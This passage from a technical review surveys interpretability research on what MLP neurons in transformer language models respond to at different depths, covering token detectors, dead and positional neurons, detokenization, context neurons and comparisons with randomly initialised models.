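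Removing the last token generally had a larger effect than removing the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers. This supports the students' labels, because a neuron that responds to a particular last word loses its activation without that word, however a student labeled the pattern. This test also covered ten times as many neurons as the annotation.

Geva and colleagues used every prefix of every sentence, so removing the last token from a prefix gives the previous prefix of the same sentence. The test therefore measures how much a neuron's activation changes from one word to the next. Lower-layer neurons tend to activate at particular words, while upper-layer neurons more often stay active over a stretch of text.

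A neuron with a steady activation may be responding to a topic, but it could also be responding to one fixed word several positions back or to the sentence's grammar. The test shows only that the neuron doesn't rely exclusively on the last word.

Foote and colleagues found related evidence in a six-layer model. For each neuron, they listed the tokens that had activated it in ten top examples, then used the list to predict its activations in ten others. The lists covered 89% of the tokens that activated neurons in the first layer and 81% in the last, but the share of predicted activations that were correct fell from 45% to 20%. Neurons in the last layer were therefore still active mostly on listed tokens, but a listed token was much less likely to activate them.

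Another of their results fits the two-part picture less well. They also predicted activations by exactly matching a token and the five tokens before it, which covered 13% of activations in the first layer and 26% in the last. They suggest that later neurons need longer and more specific contexts. Some of those contexts must be fixed phrases, because exact matching would not find them otherwise. A student would probably have called such patterns shallow.

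### The drop in active neurons near layer 10

Geva and colleagues also measured the share of neurons that were active on 4,000 random prefixes from text the model had not seen in training. This share fell towards layer 10, where semantic patterns became more common than shallow ones.

They point out the coincidence but don't explain it. One possible explanation is that a neuron for a specific context has fewer occasions to activate than a neuron for a common word, but nobody has checked whether the neurons with semantic labels were the rarely active ones. The count would also be hard to repeat in most current models, because it relies on inactive ReLU neurons having an output of exactly zero, and the gated neurons in these models almost never do.

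### Limits of the design

The study used one small model and one source of text. Wikipedia has many articles about television, battles and sport, so it isn't surprising that these subjects appear among the labels. The model's vocabulary consists of about 270,000 whole-word tokens. Most current models split rare words into pieces, so their early layers also have to combine those pieces, which this model's layers didn't need to do.

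Geva and colleagues split the articles into sentences to make the prefixes easier to read, which removed any topic established in an earlier sentence. A neuron that tracks the subject of a whole article would have little to respond to in "He left the following year". Splitting the articles probably makes upper-layer neurons look less dependent on context than they are, so it can't explain why the students found more semantic patterns in the upper layers.

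The lack of a control is more serious. Geva and colleagues report no comparison with random prefixes or with an untrained model. Even in a model with random weights, some tokens activate a neuron more than others, because each token has its own embedding. Students might have found a pattern for every neuron in that model too.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for sparse autoencoder features. They used the Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in versions with trained weights and versions with random ones. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 features. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the right tokens were marked.

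In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. In small models, such as the 70-million-parameter one, features from the random versions scored worse. Because random weights can produce features that people or programs find easy to describe, a clear label is poor evidence that a model has learned a concept.

The same study found a difference that only training produced. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

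H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on one token. The entropy is 0 if all of the activation falls on "press", and 3 bits if it is split equally between eight different tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It tended to stay lower in the random models, whose features did not become more complex with depth.

The combination of rising entropy and labels that still work is useful evidence of meaning, but high entropy alone is not. Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model random noise in place of its token embeddings, with new noise at every occurrence of a token, and entropy was high throughout.

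These are autoencoder features from the residual stream, not neurons, so the study doesn't supply the missing control. But it suggests that the 2020 finding of a pattern for every neuron needs that control more than the finding of a change from words to contexts. In an untrained model, the students might well have found a pattern for every neuron too, but they probably wouldn't have seen the change.

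### Neurons in models of program code

Geva and colleagues expected their findings to hold in other transformers and left testing this to later work. In *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024), Haider, Farooq and colleagues repeated the analysis on CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder, two models that write code. Each has 2.7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 327,680 neurons. They ran both models on Python, Go and Java files from GitHub and collected the top 50 examples for every neuron.

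The examples chosen for publication fit the original pattern fairly well. In CodeGen, a layer 1 neuron responds to the word "frame" and a layer 7 neuron to "assert". A layer 14 neuron responds to mathematics, including an equation written in a comment rather than in code. A layer 26 neuron responds to code about images, and one in layer 32 to the loss functions used to train neural networks.

Some neurons in PolyCoder don't fit this pattern. A layer 8 neuron responds to errors and exceptions in Java, whether the program logs them, prints them or tests for them. Haider and colleagues concluded from cases like this that the boundary between keywords and concepts is not very clear.

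Some of the late labels are also questionable. A layer 30 neuron responds to comments in Go, which always start with one of two fixed markers. A layer 22 neuron has the label "datasets", and two of its three printed examples contain that word. In program code, a shared concept often comes with shared spelling.

Haider and colleagues' results are hard to quantify because of how they chose neurons. They searched the top examples for strings such as "np.", the usual abbreviation for NumPy, which left 114,020 neurons, about a third of the total. They then grouped these by how often the string appeared and read about 15 to 25 neurons per layer for each library. The search favours neurons whose examples share wording, and the paper gives no count of keyword and concept neurons for each layer. It extends the work to two larger models and a new kind of text but does not improve the measurement.

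### Mostly uninterpretable neurons in Gemma 2

Ye and colleagues got a much less clear-cut result in Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 model with gated neurons. They took 50 random neurons from layer 13, about halfway through the model's 26 layers, and showed ten top texts for each to one annotator, who was also a co-author of the paper. The annotator labeled a neuron superficial if it responded to something like a particular word or digits, conceptual if it responded to a topic or another broader idea, and uninterpretable if its texts had no clear pattern.

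| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten strongest per token only | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. The annotator saw all 200 units in random order without being told where they came from. In a separate test, the annotator recognised 86% of the ordinary neurons from the size and spread of their activations, so the annotation was only partly blind.

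Of the 50 neurons sampled here, 72% had no pattern, whereas every neuron in the 2020 study had one. The true share without a pattern in that layer is probably between 58% and 83%.

Different counting rules could explain much of the gap. A neuron might have 25 top prefixes, of which five end in "press", four mention rivers, four contain dates and twelve have nothing in common. Geva and colleagues would record three patterns. An annotator who saw only ten of the 25 might find two about "press", two about rivers, one with a date and five that fit nothing, and would reasonably call the neuron uninterpretable. Neurons in the older model averaged 3.6 patterns each, which suggests that many were mixed in this way.

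Other differences are that the texts came from the web, not an encyclopedia, and that the annotator saw only the highest activations, which can miss a gated neuron's clearest pattern.

Automatic labels gave similar results. GPT-4o wrote a label for each unit based on the texts that activated it most strongly, then predicted which of 14 new texts activated the unit.

| Model and layer | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Random model |
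|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 0.751 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

The score is the share of correct guesses. Ye and colleagues state that exactly two of the 14 texts activate the unit, so answering "no" every time would score 12 out of 14, or 0.857. The scores therefore mean little on their own, and the comparison with a randomly initialised model matters more. Gemma's neurons scored only 0.031 higher than that model, and Llama's 0.095 higher. The paper's error ranges are about ±0.25, far larger than both differences.

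When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten strongest activations at each token and set the rest to zero, the neurons' score in Gemma rose to 0.772, nearly as high as the autoencoder's. The neurons' many weak activations seem to be part of what makes them hard to label.

These results challenge the claim that nearly all neurons respond to patterns people can recognise, but they provide much less evidence about the difference between lower and upper layers. Layer 13 of Gemma is at about the same relative depth as layer 9 of the older model, just below the older model's crossover. The six superficial and eight conceptual neurons found in Gemma's layer are equally consistent with a gradual change from one kind to the other and with a constant mixture. To tell these apart, the annotator would also have to read neurons from early and late layers.

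Ye and colleagues also compared the neurons' values with the vectors the transcoder uses to write out its features. Of the layer's 9,216 neurons, 527 had a value that pointed in almost the same direction as one of those vectors. In a sample of 50 such neurons, the annotator called 7 superficial, 16 conceptual and 27 uninterpretable. Among 50 neurons with no close match, 1 was called superficial, 8 conceptual and 41 uninterpretable. Interpretable neurons may therefore be a minority that other methods can also find, and a sample of ten per layer could contain many of them or very few.

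### Separating one fact from another at each depth

Ye and colleagues did run one relevant benchmark in every layer. RAVEL tests whether a model's units keep different facts about the same thing apart. Japan, for example, is in Asia and has Tokyo as its capital. The test edits some units to change one of these facts and reports two scores:

- **Causality:** how often the edit changes the intended fact.
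- **Isolation:** how often the other facts stay the same.

Isolation tended to be higher in later layers, especially for neurons. Ye and colleagues link this to the finding that later neurons are more semantic, and suggest that facts such as a country's continent may not have formed in the early layers.

But an edit that does nothing also scores high on isolation, because it leaves every other fact unchanged. In layer 13 of Gemma, the neurons had an isolation score of 0.952 but a causality score of only 0.012, meaning the edits changed the intended fact about once in 80 attempts. Higher isolation in later layers might mean that neurons there separate facts more cleanly, or that edits near the end of the model come too late to affect much. Without a rise in causality as well, the trend only weakly supports the older result.

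### A layer-by-layer survey of Llama

No published study appears to have repeated the students' reading in every layer of a current model. The closest is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which labelled groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

Shilov and colleagues ran the model on ten million prompts and estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction. A program then grouped neurons that were often influential on the same predictions. To test a group, the researchers set its neurons to zero and checked whether the prediction changed. They also kept the group, set almost all the other neurons in the same layers to zero, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. For each group that passed testing on at least ten prompts, they gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model from OpenAI, up to 100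 of those prompts and had it assign the group to one of eight classes.

The classes had different distributions over the model's 32 layers, which Shilov and colleagues number from 0:

- Neurons that help to complete split words were most common in layer 0, with a smaller peak around layers 15 to 17.
- Neurons for retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, peaked around layers 17 to 22.
- Neurons for grammar were more concentrated from layer 18 onwards.
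- Neurons that raise or lower the probability of particular tokens were concentrated in the latest layers covered. The study left out layers 30 and 31.

The early peak for split words fits the idea that lower layers process surface form. The position of grammar fits less well, because grammatical choices often depend on a particular word. For example, a group of nine neurons, spread from layer 0 to layer 29, helps the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there". The students would probably have called "ends with 'there'" a shallow pattern, yet some of these neurons are near the end of the model.

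Another group of neurons makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". Its six main neurons lie between layers 2 and 14, in the lower half of the model, where the 2020 result predicts such a pattern. The neuron in layer 14 has the largest individual effect, so responses to a single last word are not limited to the first few layers.

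The survey's labels describe what a group contributes to a prediction, while the students in the original experiment described what a single neuron's top inputs had in common. A neuron that helps with grammar in layer 25 might respond to a topic, a last word or a prediction that earlier layers have already made. The groups also cover only 10.3% of prompts, and Shilov and colleagues warn that some of the labels may be wrong or too broad.

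## Early layers: neurons for tokens, word sequences and positions

Reading a neuron's top texts can show that it responds to "substitutes", but not how common such neurons are. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, used a program to search whole models for them. They studied Meta's OPT models, which have ReLU neurons and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. For every neuron, they recorded only whether it was active at each of more than five million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, code and other sources.

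### Token detectors

Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if it had a set of one to five tokens that met two conditions:

- The neuron is active at least 95% of the time when one of these tokens appears.
- These tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.

Suppose a corpus contains "press" 1,000 times and "Press" 200 times. A neuron that activates on 980 of the former, 195 of the latter and 40 other tokens passes both tests. It responds to each of the two tokens at least 97% of the time, and they make up 1,175 of its 1,215 activations. A neuron that responded to "press" only when it meant journalists would fail the first test, because it would miss uses such as "press a button".

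The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, roughly 0.2% of its about 2.4 million neurons (64 layers of 36,864). Most respond to variants of one word that differ in capitalisation, ending or the presence of a leading space.

Together, the token detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary, although no layer covers more than about 1,500. Each layer's detectors mostly cover tokens that no lower layer's detectors cover, so layers after the first keep detecting new tokens. Voita and colleagues compare this to an ensemble whose members divide up the work. In the smaller models, the number of detectors rises over the first few layers and then falls, while models with 13 billion parameters or more already have many in the first layer.

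The same search with three-token sequences, allowing up to 50 per neuron, gave similar results. Larger models had more of these detectors, and the number of sequences they covered jumped at 30 billion parameters.

### Neurons that were never active

Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active on a sample of over 20 million tokens. They call these neurons dead. Dead neurons appeared only in the first half of the network, and in the layers that had the most of them, the remaining neurons were active least often. Larger models had more dead neurons.

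Their explanation is that lower layers deal with a limited number of surface patterns, so a large model can have dedicated neurons for some patterns and still have unused neurons. Upper layers deal with many more concepts than they have neurons, so every neuron is in use.

Some of the dead neurons may respond to something rare. A pattern that occurs on average once in 20 million tokens has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of that size. Other dead neurons may have failed during training, because a ReLU neuron that is never active gets no gradient to change its key. The count therefore doesn't show that more neurons in the lower layers would have been useless.

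### Values that point away from the current token

Voita and colleagues projected the token detectors' values onto the vocabulary and found that the words whose scores rose most included ones that often follow the detected token. For over 80% of the detectors, the value lowered the score of the token that had activated the neuron.

The residual stream at a position starts as the embedding of the current token and must eventually predict the next one. Information about the current token could fade as layers add other information to the stream, or the model could remove it directly. In a two-dimensional example, let "press" point along (1, 0) and "conference" along (0, 1), and let the stream at the word "press" be (4, 0). A neuron with activation 2 and value (0, 1) changes the stream to (4, 2), which still points mostly towards "press". If the neuron's value is (−1, 1) instead, the stream becomes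 (2, 2), which points equally towards "press" and "conference".

Vocabulary projection is more reliable here than for most early values, because OPT uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. A value that lowers a token's output score therefore points away from that token's input embedding in the residual stream. About half of random vectors would do this for any given token, so 80% is a clear tendency but leaves many exceptions. The triggering token is not always among the tokens whose scores the value lowers most.

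This tendency doesn't describe early neurons in general. Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine similarity between neurons' reading vectors and their values in 12 models with gated neurons, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The median similarity between a neuron's w_in and its value was positive in the early and middle layers and negative near the end. The typical early neuron therefore tends to strengthen what it detects, which Gerstner and Schütze suspect helps the model build up information about a concept.

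The two results are compatible, because there are too few token detectors to change a layer's median much. But the studies share no models, so gated models may also have fewer neurons that remove their own trigger.

### Families of neurons that recur between training runs

If neurons for single tokens are useful to a language model, they should reappear when the same model is trained from a different random start. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens. They averaged these correlations and subtracted the average for random mixtures of neurons to get the neuron's excess correlation. For example, a neuron with an average of 0.85, against 0.25 for the mixtures, would have an excess correlation of 0.6.

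The threshold for calling a neuron universal was 0.5. In one copy of GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons reached it, or just over 1%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

Many of these neurons fell into families, which tended to occur at particular depths. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, numbered here from 0.

| Family | What activates the neuron | Layers |
|---|---|---|
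| Single-token | A particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two |
| Position | Distance from the start of the text | Concentrated in 0–2 |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one, such as one with a comma | Most often 4–6 |
| Syntax | Grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms | No particular part of the model |

The single-token family was the most common. It includes alphabet neurons, which respond most strongly to a letter standing alone and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Universal alphabet neurons exist for 18 of the 26 English letters.

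Gurnee and colleagues discovered the previous-token family by accident, after finding a neuron that was active whenever the previous token contained a comma. They then shifted all their single-token tests by one position and found many more. These neurons depend on attention to bring in information about the previous token.

The embedding already identifies the token, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it doesn't hold everything the model needs to know about that token. They suggest that neurons for single tokens create an extended embedding with more room. A neuron that adds nearly the same vector every time "on" appears has much the same effect as a change to the embedding of "on". A common word like "on" can have four separate tokens, depending on capitalisation and the space before it, and the same letters can also occur inside longer words. Some of the neurons for a given string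 respond differently to these cases.

GPT-2 often has several neurons that respond almost identically to one token. As many as 105 universal neurons respond to the marker at the start of a text. But very few of these similar neurons have almost the same weights. They may respond differently to rarer patterns, or the model may average their outputs to reduce errors.

The families describe a small minority of neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues selected because they expected them to be easy to interpret. The other 95% or more may still be meaningful. If a model represents a phrase with a combination of neurons, another copy might represent it with a different combination, and no single neuron would have a close match.

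### One phrase spread over several neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found such combinations in the Pythia models. They trained probes limited to a few neurons to recognise 21 two-word phrases, such as "prime factors", and to separate each phrase from others that shared one of its words.

Many single neurons did this almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model was active on both "prime factors" and the word piece "Coven" after "International". Its strongest activations did not show this. Over ten billion tokens of training text, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

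The phrase "social security" shows how the model can still use such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that respond to the phrase and mostly ignore its two words when they appear apart. Each of the three is more active on some unrelated text than on "social security", so a high activation from one of them is ambiguous. Their sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. With invented numbers, it works like this:

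| End of the text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| "national security" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An unrelated phrase | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Another unrelated phrase | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Neuron A activates more strongly for the first unrelated phrase than for "social security". A later neuron that adds up all three activations and outputs zero for totals below 7 responds only to "social security". The unrelated phrases can each have their own set of three neurons, sharing only one with this set, so a layer can recognise many more phrases than it has neurons.

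Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-token sequence can end at any given position. "Social security" and "prime factors" never use neuron A at the same position, so the model only has to tell them apart. The model also needs to share neurons, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and even the small fraction that matters would be too many for one neuron each.

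Recognising a pair of words also requires a sharp distinction between one word being present and both. Suppose a neuron's key gives a dot product of 1 when either word is present and 2 when both are. Adding a bias of −1.5 makes these −0.5 and 0.5. Pythia's activation function, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), turns them into about −0.15 and 0.35, which are not very different. If the key and the bias are ten times as large, the outputs are about 0 and 5. Neurons that share many phrases should therefore have long keys and large negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination most clearly in the first quarter of the layers in every model they studied.

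The study didn't change these neurons' activations and measure the effect on the model's predictions for "social security", so it doesn't prove that the model uses their sum. Neurons that together identify a phrase could also each represent one part of its meaning. However, single neurons recognised the phrases better than random directions in the same layer did, which suggests that individual neurons matter.

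### Dedicated neurons or shared ones

Voita and colleagues describe early neurons that each respond to one pattern, while the "social security" study describes early neurons that each respond to many. The results differ partly because the first concerns single tokens and the second concerns phrases. A model has about 50,000 tokens but billions of possible pairs, so it could easily have dedicated neurons for common words and shared ones for phrases.

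The studies also selected neurons differently. The 95% tests exclude any neuron that responds to many unrelated phrases as well as to a token. The probing work started from phrases and included any neuron that helped to recognise them, even if it also responded to unrelated phrases. The detectors make up about 0.2% of the neurons in the largest OPT model, so most of the others could respond to many unrelated phrases without contradicting Voita and colleagues.

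Model size probably explains part of the difference for longer sequences. The jump in three-token sequences came at 30 billion parameters, while the largest Pythia model has 6.9 billion. Within the Pythia family, size made little difference to how many neurons a probe needed for two-word phrases. If the dead neurons in a large model's lower layers really are spare, the model has thousands available there, and sharing neurons is less necessary.

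The activation function seems to matter less for single-token neurons. GPT-2 uses GELU and still has plenty of them. There are also examples in gated models. The blog post *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* mentions a neuron in Llama-3-8B that responds strongly to "Android". But the 95% tests would need a new definition of "active" for these models, because their neurons' activations are almost never exactly zero.

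*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) found that in a few gated neurons per layer, different negative inputs to the gate separated grammatical words such as determiners and prepositions, most strongly in early layers. Clamping these negative values made several families of models much worse at predicting text and less accurate on tests of grammar. A count that treats negative gate values as inactive would miss these neurons at the tokens they distinguish.

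Even a small change in design can alter the result. The OPT model with 350 million parameters has no dead neurons, and its neurons respond to many more different tokens than those in the other OPT models. Unlike them, it applies normalisation after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. A fair test of the effect of size would need otherwise identical models and the same criteria for all of them.

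### Detokenization

The pieces of a split word often mean little by themselves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, proposed that early neurons help turn the pieces back into words and phrases, a process they called de-tokenization. One of their examples is a neuron that responds to "ing" when it completes "Trending". Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, cite another example from the same work, in which neurons respond to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian".

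At the position of "arian", the residual stream starts with only the embedding of that piece, which could also end "vegetarian" or "librarian". An attention head can add information about "Libert" from the previous position. If a neuron's key matches both pieces and its bias is negative, as in the "social security" example, the neuron is active only when the two occur together. Its value can then add information about the political movement that neither piece carries alone.

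Elhage and colleagues found similar neurons for words in a particular language. Three separate neurons respond to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, but none responds to the English verb. First-layer neurons can also depend on wider context. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes one in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

Elhage and colleagues' examples come from models with an unusual activation function, SoLU, which multiplies each input by its softmax weight. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0) but (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so it favours patterns that have their own neuron over patterns spread across several. With SoLU, the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret rose from about 35% to 60% in most model sizes. The same researchers had made almost no progress in interpreting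 early neurons in ordinary models, as one would expect if those neurons jointly represent many phrases. They later became less confident in the percentages because people had judged neurons only by their strongest activations. The models also had an extra normalisation step that could restore the weaker, spread-out patterns, so SoLU may have hidden this sharing of neurons more than it removed it.

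Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested detokenization by changing activations inside Llama-2-7B. They artificially split words that are normally a single token, so "poor" became "po" and "or". Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the stream at the last piece and the stream for the intact word, taken near the end of the model.

The model tended to make more normal predictions after splits with higher canonicity scores. In the highest-scoring fifth of splits, its most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest-scoring fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" hardly changed the predictions. When the pieces were "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

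Busigin and Pinter then paired a successful split with a failed one that shared a piece. For example, "po" and "or" give a good representation of "poor", but "err" and "or" give a bad one of "error". The researchers copied the output of one attention or MLP layer from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". A score of 100% would mean the result matched the successful run. The important layer was layer 1, which is the second layer, counting from 0.

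- **Different first pieces, as in "poor" and "error".** Copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. No MLP layer closed more than 28%.
- **Different last pieces, as in "folder" and "food", both starting with "fo".** Copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%.

Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece to the last position, where the MLP layer combines it with the piece already there. In pairs with different first pieces, copying the attention output also raised agreement with the intact word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, while copying it from an unrelated word raised agreement only to 3.9%.

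Longer words took a few more layers. The residual stream at the last position carried enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Both steps appeared in all twelve models tested, at depths that depended on how each model represents position.

| Position method | Models | Layer at which 80% of the gap closes, for two pieces |
|---|---|---|
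| Rotary: attention compares relative positions | Llama-2, Gemma 2, GPT-J, three Pythia models | 1–3 |
| ALiBi: attention has a penalty for distance | BLOOM | 5 |
| Learned: each position has its own embedding | GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT | 5–10 |

Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that rotary models can find the preceding token in one step, while models with learned positions first have to work out which token that is. This would fit the depth of the previous-token neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which are most common in layers 4–6, since two larger GPT-2 models reach the 80% mark shortly after that, at layer 7.

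A probe on the early stream could predict whether a split would succeed, using only the difference between the average stream vectors of successful and failed splits as its direction. In Llama-2-7B, it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time for words on their own and 97% for words in sentences. The test left out the middle 60% of splits, which were neither clear successes nor clear failures, and this made the task easier.

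Busigin and Pinter also argue that the MLP layer doesn't retrieve a stored word. When they multiplied its output by factors between 0 and 4, canonicity changed smoothly, rising up to the normal strength and then falling. This is weak evidence against the key-value account, because scaling a vector after the layer has computed it would change the result smoothly even if the vector had come from one neuron dedicated to the word. The key-value account also doesn't require the layer to retrieve only one entry.

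The study examines MLPs only as whole layers, each with 11,008 neurons in Llama-2-7B, so it can't show whether a few dedicated neurons or many shared ones rebuild "poor". It also covers only English words that have a single token, because the method needs an intact version for comparison. Rare names and technical terms, which are always split into several tokens, may work differently.

### Neurons that respond to position

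Some early neurons respond to where a token is in the text and hardly at all to what it is. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring how much a neuron's activity depends on position:

I = (1/T) Σ [ fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of positions (2,048), fₚ is how often the neuron is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. Using natural logarithms, the score is 0 for a neuron that is equally active at every position and 0.69 for one that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second.

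Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if its score was above 0.05. This threshold is low. A neuron that is active a third of the time in the first half of the positions and two thirds of the time in the second would score 0.057, although the text may still strongly influence it. They therefore separated weak patterns from strong ones, in which the neuron is always or never active over some range of positions, whatever the text.

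The clearest strong patterns are in the second layer of the smallest OPT model. Ten of that layer's 3,072 neurons switch on and off at regular intervals along the text. Their intervals are shifted so that together they cover every position, and none is redundant. Larger models have no such neurons and rely on broader patterns, such as neurons that are active only near the start of the text. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar variety of position neurons in GPT-2.

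OPT and GPT-2 use learned position embeddings, which most current models have replaced with rotary ones. Position neurons don't depend on such embeddings, though. Voita and colleagues trained a small model with no position information, and it still developed neurons with strong positional patterns, although none switched on and off at regular intervals.

These neurons are exceptions to the view that every key stores a textual pattern and every value represents a set of likely next tokens. Their keys match a direction in the residual stream that carries position, and the values of the strongest ones don't project to any meaningful set of tokens. The key-value arithmetic still applies to them, but later layers probably use what they add to the stream.

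Geva and colleagues' students could easily have missed a position neuron like this. Its top prefixes would be similar in length but share no words or subject, and the students were not looking for patterns in length. They reported a textual pattern for all 160 neurons, so either the sample contained no position neurons or a student found a chance resemblance among a position neuron's prefixes.

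## Middle layers: neurons for topics, contexts and concepts

A context neuron is active throughout one kind of text, such as French or program code, and mostly inactive elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues searched for such neurons in the Pythia models, where they had also found neurons shared by many phrases in the early layers. They expected contexts to have dedicated neurons. Knowing that a text is in French helps to predict almost every word in it, so interference from other features would worsen many predictions. Contexts are also harder to represent with shared neurons than phrases are, because several contexts can apply at once. For example, a single text can be French, legal and about fishing.

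### Finding context neurons with one-neuron probes

The search used speeches from the European Parliament in several languages, source files from GitHub, and the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. For French, it worked roughly like this:

1. Average each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a sequence.
2. Keep the neurons whose averages differ most between French and other sequences.
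3. Train a probe on one neuron at a time. With a single input, the probe can do little more than set a threshold and call everything above it French.
4. Score the probe by F1 on new sequences.

A neuron that responded only to French nouns would also have a higher average activation on French text, so Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation at every token. They describe three context neurons in detail, for French, the programming language Go and US patents. They also give Python code as an example of a context. They found most context neurons in the middle layers.

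The Go neuron is in layer 6 of a 16-layer model, counting from 0. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the neuron responds to it only in Go code. Such a neuron gives later layers information that the token itself lacks, since what usually follows "return" depends on the language.

To test whether models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed one at zero and measured the loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. In the smallest model they studied, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing a French neuron raised that loss by only 0.2%. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

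If the very small model's loss was 3 before, an 8% rise adds 0.24, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. In the larger model, a 0.2% rise from a loss of 2 lowers that probability by only 0.4%. A single neuron hardly matters there, perhaps because the larger model has several neurons for French or because it recognises French without depending on any one neuron.

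The labels are also approximate. Many of the code neurons are inactive in comments, and the French neuron responds to French names in text written in other languages.

Some neurons identified by probing respond to something broader than the probe's target. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the names of athletes in a particular sport, then computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most responded to anything about the sport, and the one identified for hockey seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron separated the titles of scientific papers from other text with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which are too rare in a random sample of text to affect the score.

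### Regions, medicine and numbers of people

GPT-2 also has topic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons that recur between training runs and found one that responds most strongly to places in Canada, one for Japan and one for Latin America. Another is active in medical writing, and many are active whenever the text is not in English. A neuron's closest match in a model from another training run tended to be at a similar depth, so the roles of the layers are at least partly consistent between runs.

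Elhage and colleagues found a more abstract example in the middle layers of the SoLU models, whose unusual activation function makes neurons easier to interpret. This neuron responds to numbers, written as numerals or words, only when they count people. When the model processes "twelve" in "The crash injured twelve passengers", it has not yet processed "passengers", so it has to infer from "injured" that the number refers to people. The texts that activate this neuron may have no words or subject in common, so it is a clearer example of a neuron responding to meaning than the television neuron.

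Elhage and colleagues describe a rough layout in which early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases, middle layers deal with abstract ideas such as "a clause that describes music", and late layers turn concepts back into tokens. They call this layout very preliminary. Their examples come from four models with 16 to 64 layers, and they don't count the neurons of each kind in a layer.

Some context neurons occur in the first layer. Elhage and colleagues also found one in a model with a single layer. It responds to base64, a way of writing data as strings such as "aGVsbG8", and makes further base64 tokens more likely. A few characters are enough to identify base64, and the first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English probably also relies on surface clues. Recognising that a number counts people takes more steps than detecting such clues.

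### Four stages instead of two

Geva and colleagues found more semantic patterns in the upper layers, which suggests that meaning keeps increasing with depth. The layout that Elhage and colleagues describe puts the most abstract neurons in the middle. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, develop this second picture into four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
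|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and phrases | Deleting the first layer ruins the predictions |
| Feature engineering | Build features for meaning and context | Probes improve, but the next-token prediction hardly does |
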